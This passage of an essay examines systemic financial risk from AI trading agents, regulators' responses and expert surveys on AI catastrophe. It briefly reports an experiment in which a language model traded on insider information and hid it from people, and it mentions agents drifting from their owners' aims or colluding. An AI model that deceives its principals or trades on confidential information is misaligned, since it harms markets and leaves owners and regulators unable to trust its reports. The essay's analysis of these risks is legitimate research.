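The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was much larger. At around 2:40 p.m., US share indices suddenly fell by 9%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?*. Two US regulators reported in September that a single large sell order had started the fall.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the records of every trade in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the share prices of 500 large US companies, on the day of the crash and the three days before. They focused on high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. These traders kept trading as they had before while a large automated program sold E-minis and the price fell.

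In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but did contribute to it. The high-frequency traders took offers already on the market before slower traders could. For example, suppose buyers want only a few more contracts at $1,100, and the next best offer is $1,099. A fast program that sells first gets $1,100, and a slower seller has to accept $1,099. The difference is small on an ordinary day, but when many people want to sell at once, this fast selling helps push the price down.

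The high-frequency programs weren't malfunctioning. They had behaved in much the same way over the previous three days, so testing one of them then would probably have found nothing alarming. This supports the critics' complaint about testing systems one at a time better than anything in the simulated markets does. But the episode also supports the reply to the critics, because exchanges kept complete records, regulators could demand them, and economists knew how to analyse them. A five-second automatic halt in E-mini trading also helped stop the fall, and prices soon recovered.

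### How a small loss grows

Economists can explain how a small fall in prices becomes a large one. Suppose a group of investment funds owns shares worth 100, bought with 10 of their own money and 90 they borrowed. Their lenders limit their holdings to ten times their own money.

1. Bad news lowers share prices by 1%. The shares are now worth 99, but the funds still owe 90, so their own money has fallen to 9.
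2. The funds may now hold only 90 in shares, so they have to sell 9 and repay some of their debt.
3. The sale lowers the price again, which reduces their own money and forces them to sell more.

The outcome depends on how much each sale moves the price. The table assumes that a sale twice as large has twice the effect.

| Fall in price when the funds sell 9 | Total fall in price | Funds' own money at the end |
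|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 8.2 |
| 1% | 5.0% | 5.9 |
| 2% | 18% | 0.9 |

The spiral roughly doubles the original loss in the first row and nearly wipes out the funds in the last, even though the bad news was the same in both and every fund obeyed its lenders.

AI could move a market from the first row to the last. When investors use different models, some buy when others sell, which supports the price. If they all rely on the same model, they are more likely to sell together and find few buyers. Losses can then spread to institutions that never owned the shares. If funds can't repay their bank loans, the banks may have to sell assets too, which lowers other prices.

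Speed makes the process harder to stop. In the last row, the first five rounds of selling cause nearly all the damage. A central bank would have about five days to lend money or buy shares if each round took a day, but only about five seconds if AI agents completed each round in a second.

### Eleven features of AI and five old problems

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole. They began with five familiar sources of systemic risk:

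- Liquidity mismatch: a bank lends money for years, but its depositors can ask for theirs today, so it can't pay them all at once.
- Common exposure: many institutions would lose money from the same event, such as a wave of mortgage defaults.
- Interconnectedness: when one institution fails, those that deal with it also lose money.
- Lack of substitutes: customers have nowhere else to go if a critical service stops, as they might if a major card payment network failed.
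- Leverage: borrowing magnifies losses, as it did for the funds in the example.

They then listed eleven existing features of AI and judged which of these sources each feature could worsen. The table shows some of these connections.

| Feature of AI | What could happen | Sources of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Few providers | Many firms depend on a supplier that they can't easily replace | Interconnectedness, lack of substitutes |
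| Similar models | Firms hold similar assets and react to bad news in the same way | Common exposure, leverage |
| Excessive trust | Users follow AI advice blindly, then abandon it after an error | Common exposure, liquidity mismatch |
| Speed | Investors react to a shock before anyone can intervene | Interconnectedness, leverage |
| Reliance on past data | Firms underestimate rare disasters and take too much risk | Common exposure, liquidity mismatch |

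Only one feature, the difficulty of monitoring AI, worsens all five sources. Concentration among providers and the similarity of models each worsen four. The report's summary, which began as a draft by Google's NotebookLM, an AI tool, lists the features "in order of importance". That is misleading, because the order largely reflects how many sources each feature affects. As Cecchetti and colleagues say in the main text, a feature that affects two sources could be more dangerous than one that affects four. They don't estimate how likely or costly any of these problems is, so a regulator could use the list to decide what to examine, but not to judge how serious the risks are.

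Their remedies mostly adapt existing rules:

- Banks might need more capital (money from their owners that can absorb losses), and more assets that they can sell quickly.
- Exchanges might need broader circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too far. One difficulty is that prices can become much more volatile as they approach the limit, which makes a halt more likely.
- AI providers could have to bear some of the losses that their products cause, and firms that use AI could have to show that they understand it.
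- Funds, insurers and traders could have to label products that rely heavily on AI.
- Supervisors need more specialist staff and ideally their own AI systems, which countries could pay for together.

Several of these ideas draw on the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, who have argued that AI could make financial crises faster and more severe. Cecchetti and colleagues cite them in suggesting that central banks may have to lend much more quickly and to a wider range of institutions. They also cite the pair on how authorities should organise themselves, since an authority that leaves AI to its IT department may overlook AI's effects on markets.

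In an earlier paper, Danielsson and other colleagues explained that AI manages risks well when it has a clear objective and a lot of data on repeated events. Financial crises are rare, and much of the danger comes from how people react to one another. A program might therefore manage a bank's everyday risks very well, and so earn the bank managers' trust, but have little relevant data to draw on when a crisis begins.

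Financial economists also draw on AI safety research. Cecchetti and colleagues cite an experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, when they argue that regulators should review the rules on insider trading. In the experiment, a language model traded on confidential information and hid this from people. Research on single models is useful here because a market-abuse rule may depend on whether a trading agent can deceive its owner.

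### Are the existing tools enough?

Cecchetti and colleagues answer with a qualified yes. Based on developments up to autumn 2025, they think regulators can probably keep the financial system resilient by adjusting their existing tools. But they also say that concentration among AI providers, similar models and more frequent cyberattacks may require fundamental changes to the rules for banks. This is a large qualification, because some of these are among the main ways they expect AI to cause trouble.

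They also point out that EU financial authorities can't regulate AI providers directly, since providers aren't financial institutions and most are based outside the EU. An authority can make a bank hold more capital in case a model fails, but it can't order the developer to fix the model.

The report briefly covers two possible developments that are closer to the critics' concerns. Humans could lose control of AI, or they could rely on it so completely that they can no longer do important tasks themselves. Cecchetti and colleagues say the second could have lasting consequences even if the AI behaves ethically. This is close to part of *Gradual Disempowerment*, but they consider only how the two developments would affect the financial system. They also worry that mass job disruption could increase inequality and populism and leave borrowers unable to repay their debts.

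The report deliberately leaves out more disruptive scenarios for the wider economy because they are so uncertain. It passes the topic and mechanism tests for multi-agent risk in finance, but not the test of including the catastrophic case. The omission is sensible for advisers to a financial regulator, but it means the report isn't evidence that economists have examined those scenarios and found them manageable.

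### What central banks worry about now

The Bank of England changed its position within a year. In January 2026, Computer Weekly reported, a committee of MPs accused the Bank and another regulator of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to serious harm. The Bank rejected the charge in April. It said it was already running simulations to test whether AI agents would sell together in a crisis, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

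By June, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, was saying in her speech *Agents of change* that regulators had not designed their rules with autonomous agents in mind. She doubted that a human could realistically approve everything an agent does. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, noted that the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

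Breeden said that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. So there is little real trading by AI agents to observe yet, and the evidence from 2010 concerns much simpler programs. The Bank is therefore experimenting with simulated markets, together with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. They want to know which features of an agent's design make it copy other traders. Breeden also raised the possibility of a "kill switch" that would limit or stop trading across a whole market, and of building public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

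She was also concerned that agents' objectives might drift from what their owners intended, which she described as a form of misalignment. Better alignment would therefore reduce systemic risk where many firms use the same agent, although well-aligned agents could still all sell at once if each was protecting its own client.

The Bank's concern has continued to grow. In November, Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reported that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had warned that AI trading agents might collude or make it harder to find buyers in a crisis. Later that month, the committee assessed what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

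Much of what central banks say about AI concerns other dangers. Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In a letter published in August 2026 (FSB, 2026), he called cyberattacks the most immediate concern. He also warned that optimism about AI, combined with high share prices and borrowing, could make a market fall worse. The Bank of England had a similar worry in November. Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest companies building AI data centres were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026.

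If investors lost confidence in those companies, the result could be a serious but familiar kind of financial crisis. It could happen even if AI never harmed anyone and simply earned less than investors expected. Counting every central bank warning about AI and financial stability would therefore overstate how much work central banks do on interacting agents.

The FSB's practical advice also concentrates on individual firms. In June 2026, it proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that adopt AI, which it has since finalised. They cover matters such as board oversight and the management of AI at different stages of its use. These practices may well prevent mistakes inside a bank, but many well-run banks can still choose the same model and sell the same shares at the same time. The FSB does pay attention to shared suppliers elsewhere. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth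 AI report* (2025) describes an October 2025 report on how authorities could monitor the industry's reliance on a few technology companies.

None of this work would appear in a count of AI safety organisations, and Franklin found that prominent governance documents contain hardly any rules to protect the financial system from AI. On this subject, people who measure neglect by looking only at the AI field are clearly missing a lot.

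### What carries over beyond finance

The basic ideas apply to any sector in which AI systems depend on one another. Freight companies can share a supplier, and automated warehouses can all order the same scarce part at once. Some precautions could also be used in other sectors. Breeden asks whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a cyberattack, as in a Ukrainian scheme called "Power Banking". Water companies or hospitals could make similar arrangements. A regulator could also require them to work without their AI supplier for a day, to test whether their staff still know how to do the job.

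Stress tests are harder to transfer. A financial authority imagines a severe recession and estimates how much each bank would lose. If a bank would lose more than its capital, the authority can order it to raise more. This works because losses are measured in money, the authority knows roughly how much a bank can lose before it fails, and the bank has to obey. A stress test for gradual disempowerment would need to measure how much influence citizens had lost and how much they could lose before they could no longer get it back, and there is no agreed measure of either.

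Exchanges can use circuit breakers because most trades can wait. An hour's halt may lose an investor money, but it would cause a blackout if it stopped a city from balancing its electricity supply. Regulators could still pause some AI agents safely if people or simpler programs were ready to take over, which is another reason to preserve those alternatives. Circuit breakers also depend on an exchange's authority over its traders, and no exchange has that authority over rival governments in a race.

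Financial rescues also come from outside the part of the system that has failed. A central bank can create money and lend it to a bank that has run out, because people still trust the central bank. It can't restore lost skills or political influence in the same way. If Carvalho is right that governments may come to depend on AI companies for revenue, regulators might be weaker than the firms they are trying to control.

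Financial tools are also mostly designed for sudden trouble. Gradual disempowerment could take decades, during which companies might make record profits, borrowers might repay their loans on time, and banks might pass every stress test, even as people lost control of the economy. Financial economics covers multi-agent risk within markets well, but it helps much less with a slow loss of power.

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents together attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The AI developer that ran the agents and independent AI safety research groups published investigations of the attack. So in this case at least, the field that critics accuse of neglecting interacting agents did most of the investigating.

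## What expert surveys say about scale and likelihood

Financial regulators left the most disruptive scenarios out of their analysis, but researchers can survey experts on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each of the 24 risks in the MIT catalogue could do by 2030. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The survey defined catastrophe broadly enough that a million engineers losing a year's work could count as one.

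### Who answered

Saeri and colleagues emailed people from a database they had compiled, asked participants to nominate colleagues, published a self-nomination form, and approached others through professional networks. They invited 826 people through the first two routes, and 163 of them took part. Most of the other 109 participants presumably nominated themselves or came through the networks. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

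The published breakdown covers employers but not disciplines. Of the 227 people it includes, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations, 12 in government and nine at leading AI companies. Many panellists became co-authors of the paper, and their affiliations give a rough idea of their fields. One affiliation is a faculty of economics, and none is a department of political science. Most are only a university or company, so some of these co-authors may also be economists or political scientists.

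The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. In September 2025, each panellist divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk on which they claimed expertise. In October and November, they saw everyone's answers and comments and could change their own answers. Of the 272 panellists, 214 completed all three rounds.

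### Systemic risks beside model-level risks

Panellists estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 in two possible futures. Under "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the average estimates.

| Risk | Panellists who claimed expertise | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
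|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | 11–19% | 11% |
| Multi-agent risks | 109 | 5–18% | 5–10% |

The 17% for misalignment is the estimate under mitigations plus the eight-point fall that Saeri and colleagues report. The ranges follow from three of their statements: every risk still had at least a 5% chance under mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%, and the largest falls were eight to ten points.

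On these estimates, power centralisation is about as likely to cause a catastrophe as misalignment. The order of the rows means little because the 95% intervals overlap, running from 12% to 25% for power centralisation and from 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities. The panel didn't regard systemic risks as minor. Federal documents mention power centralisation even less often than misalignment, but expert opinion probably doesn't explain the difference.

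All panellists, whether or not they claimed expertise, could also choose up to three risks that worried them most. Power centralisation came second with 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and just ahead of dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Panellists did not need a definition of catastrophe to answer this question, so their choices are probably better evidence of how seriously the panel takes power centralisation than the probability estimates are.

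The panel expected pragmatic measures to cut the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, but the chance of one from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. One panellist thought AI developers could make a race less intense fairly easily, for example by setting up a shared insurance company and policing each other through it, but was less sure that rival governments could. Another thought power centralisation would persist because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it.

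Saeri and colleagues conclude that the structural causes of such risks are a matter for competition policy, labour protections and governance rather than developers' safety teams. This supports part of the reply to the critics, because it assigns the problem to fields outside AI safety, but it doesn't show that those fields have solved it. The scenario also left "pragmatic" measures vague, so one panellist may have imagined voluntary standards and another a treaty. Panellists didn't have to say which measures would work.

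Panellists disagreed about whether multi-agent risk is a separate danger. One saw interacting agents mainly as a catalyst for other risks. Another feared that people would come to depend on millions of agents whose combined behaviour nobody had planned, so much that they could no longer switch them off to find out what was wrong. This panellist expected the resulting loss of human agency to be "highly neglected" over the next five years, which is almost the same complaint the critics make.

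### A million engineers out of work

Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or something supposedly comparable in one of eight other areas. For democratic norms, the threshold was "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

One panellist showed how low the financial threshold is. If a million software engineers who each earn $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, they would together lose $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output. That would be awful for many of them, but they might all be back at work the following year, and the panellist thought it could easily happen in a future that goes well. Research that traced AI's effects only as far as losses like these would fail the third test of coverage.

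The severity scale also combined the $100 billion figure with the words "economic collapse". Respondents who went by the words would have imagined a much worse event than those who went by the figure.

The panellists' comments suggest that they did interpret the scale differently:

- On fraud, one treated the threshold as $20 billion a year, presumably by spreading $100 billion over five years, and concluded that AI scams had already passed it.
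- On governance failure, one gave a 40% chance of catastrophe and described autonomous weapons that could threaten anyone's survival.
- On power centralisation, one wrote about large companies driving AI start-ups out of business, and rated the losses severe, one level below catastrophic.
- On loss of human agency, one gave a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, partly because of gradual disempowerment.

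Only the second and fourth comments clearly concern the kind of catastrophe the critics worry about. Averages that combine such answers can't show how many experts expect an irreversible disaster.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some risks already cost more than that each year. They also suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. But these qualifications are easy to miss. The project's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the 18-out-of-24 result in its first takeaway but the threshold only further down, so someone who read only the takeaways could reasonably think the result refers to mass death.

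Estimates are far lower when the threshold is stricter. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that used thresholds such as 800 million deaths, where the estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The highest of these is about a sixtieth of the Delphi panel's figure for dangerous capabilities. Some of the gap may come from who answered, because the tournaments used different forecasters, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled generalists do.

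### How much the percentages can bear

If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks are related. It would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, and 10% if all 18 estimates described the same event. The true figure could easily be closer to 10%, because one disaster can belong to several categories. A company racing its competitors might release an unsafe model that criminals then use for a huge cyberattack, and panellists could count this under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, governance failure and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues didn't estimate the combined chance, and they warn readers against inferring it.

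A few pessimists can also raise an average well above what most experts said. If nine experts say 5% and the tenth says 60%, the average is 10.5%, which is above the 10% benchmark even though nine of the ten gave half that. This matters for the panel because its members disagreed most about how likely the extreme outcomes were.

The lowest estimates are also questionable. Even under pragmatic mitigations, the panel's estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 were at least 5% for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content. One panellist thought toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe without something like widespread institutional collapse. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes may simply put a few in each. Another panellist wondered how much bias influenced the round numbers people chose.

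The comparison between risks is more reliable than the percentages, because all respondents used the same scale for every risk. Even so, lost wages can reach $100 billion without anything like societal collapse, which may have raised the estimate for inequality and unemployment.

### What economists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute and several universities ran a separate survey between October 2025 and February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper on the survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues, compares five groups: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public. The survey included 69 economists, according to the institute's summary as reposted by beSpacific.

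In every group, the median respondent expected large advances in AI by 2030 and US economic growth of 2.5% a year, only slightly above the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect in the medium run. Economists and AI company employees therefore seem to disagree less about the most likely outcome than their public arguments suggest.

Respondents also considered a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's original summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economists on average gave this scenario a 14% chance of coming closest to reality. The table shows their forecasts for the US economy in that scenario, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports them.

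| Indicator | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

Growth of 3.5% a year would leave the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5%. That is a big gain, but 3.5% is far below the 10% a year in Jones's example. The fall in the share of adults who work or look for work is also less dramatic than it first appears, because an ageing population would lower that share anyway. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives a forecast of 59.2% in 2050 even if AI progresses slowly. In the rapid scenario, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile was 45.5% to 61%, so even towards the pessimistic end, nearly half of American adults would still be working or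 looking for work.

The economists sound much calmer than the Delphi panel, but some of the difference may come from the word "catastrophic". The US labour force has about 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 4% to 6% would put roughly 3.4 million more people out of work. If each lost $50,000 in pay over a year, they would lose $170 billion in total. By the Delphi panellist's reasoning, this would be a catastrophe, although 6% is close to the average US unemployment rate since the Second World War. So an economist who expects an ordinary weak labour market and a panellist who expects catastrophic harm could be predicting the same thing.

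### Questions that economists did not have to answer

The main forecasts cover growth, productivity, work and wealth. They don't include the chance of extinction or of a permanent loss of human control, and nobody can infer that chance from the answers. An economist who thought there was a 5% chance that AI would kill everyone could still give 3.5% as the most likely rate of growth. The moderate forecasts are therefore not evidence that economists have considered and rejected the possibility of catastrophe.

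They would also be a poor warning of gradual disempowerment. In Restrepo's model, people can keep working while their share of total income falls towards zero, so high labour force participation doesn't rule out the economic part of disempowerment. The wealth forecast is more relevant to the concentration of power. But the richest tenth of Americans is more than 30 million people, and an economy in which they own 80% of the wealth is very different from one run by a tiny group.

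Katja Grace and colleagues asked more than 2,700 AI researchers a more direct question in 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. This threshold excludes the million unemployed engineers but includes the worst outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe. The question set no deadline, so the 5% isn't comparable with the Delphi estimates for 2030.

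Standing panels of economists don't fill the gap well. The University of Chicago's Clark Center, for example, regularly asks eminent economists whether they agree with short statements. This works better for questions about wages or growth than for questions about small chances of disaster. Political scientists don't seem to have even an equivalent of the institute's survey. The Teaching, Research and International Policy project has polled international relations scholars for years, so it could ask them how likely an AI race is to cause a war or a loss of human control.

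### Concern and research effort

Opinion surveys don't measure how much work people do on a risk. About 64 Delphi panellists put power centralisation among their three greatest concerns, and 80 claimed expertise in it, but Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people trying to reduce the risk of extreme power concentration. The gap is larger for multi-agent risk, where 109 panellists said they were experts but McAleese counted only 18 technical staff in groups working on this and related subjects.

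McAleese's count is incomplete, and some panellists may have claimed expertise because they had read about the subject or dealt with it briefly at work. Either way, choosing a risk from a list takes a few seconds, and the person who chooses it may work on something unrelated.

The Delphi panel is not a representative sample of economists or political scientists, or even of everyone who has thought about AI risk. An economist who looked into the subject, found it overblown and moved on to other work would probably not have qualified or volunteered. Panellists also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and may have specialised in those risks because they already found them alarming. The institute's 69 economists are a better guide to their discipline, but they are not a random sample either, since they are leading academics who agreed to fill in a long survey about AI.

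A more useful survey would randomly sample members of the main professional associations. It would include separate questions about a large loss that an economy recovers from, a permanent loss of human control, and extinction. It would also record how many hours respondents had spent researching each of these in the past year.
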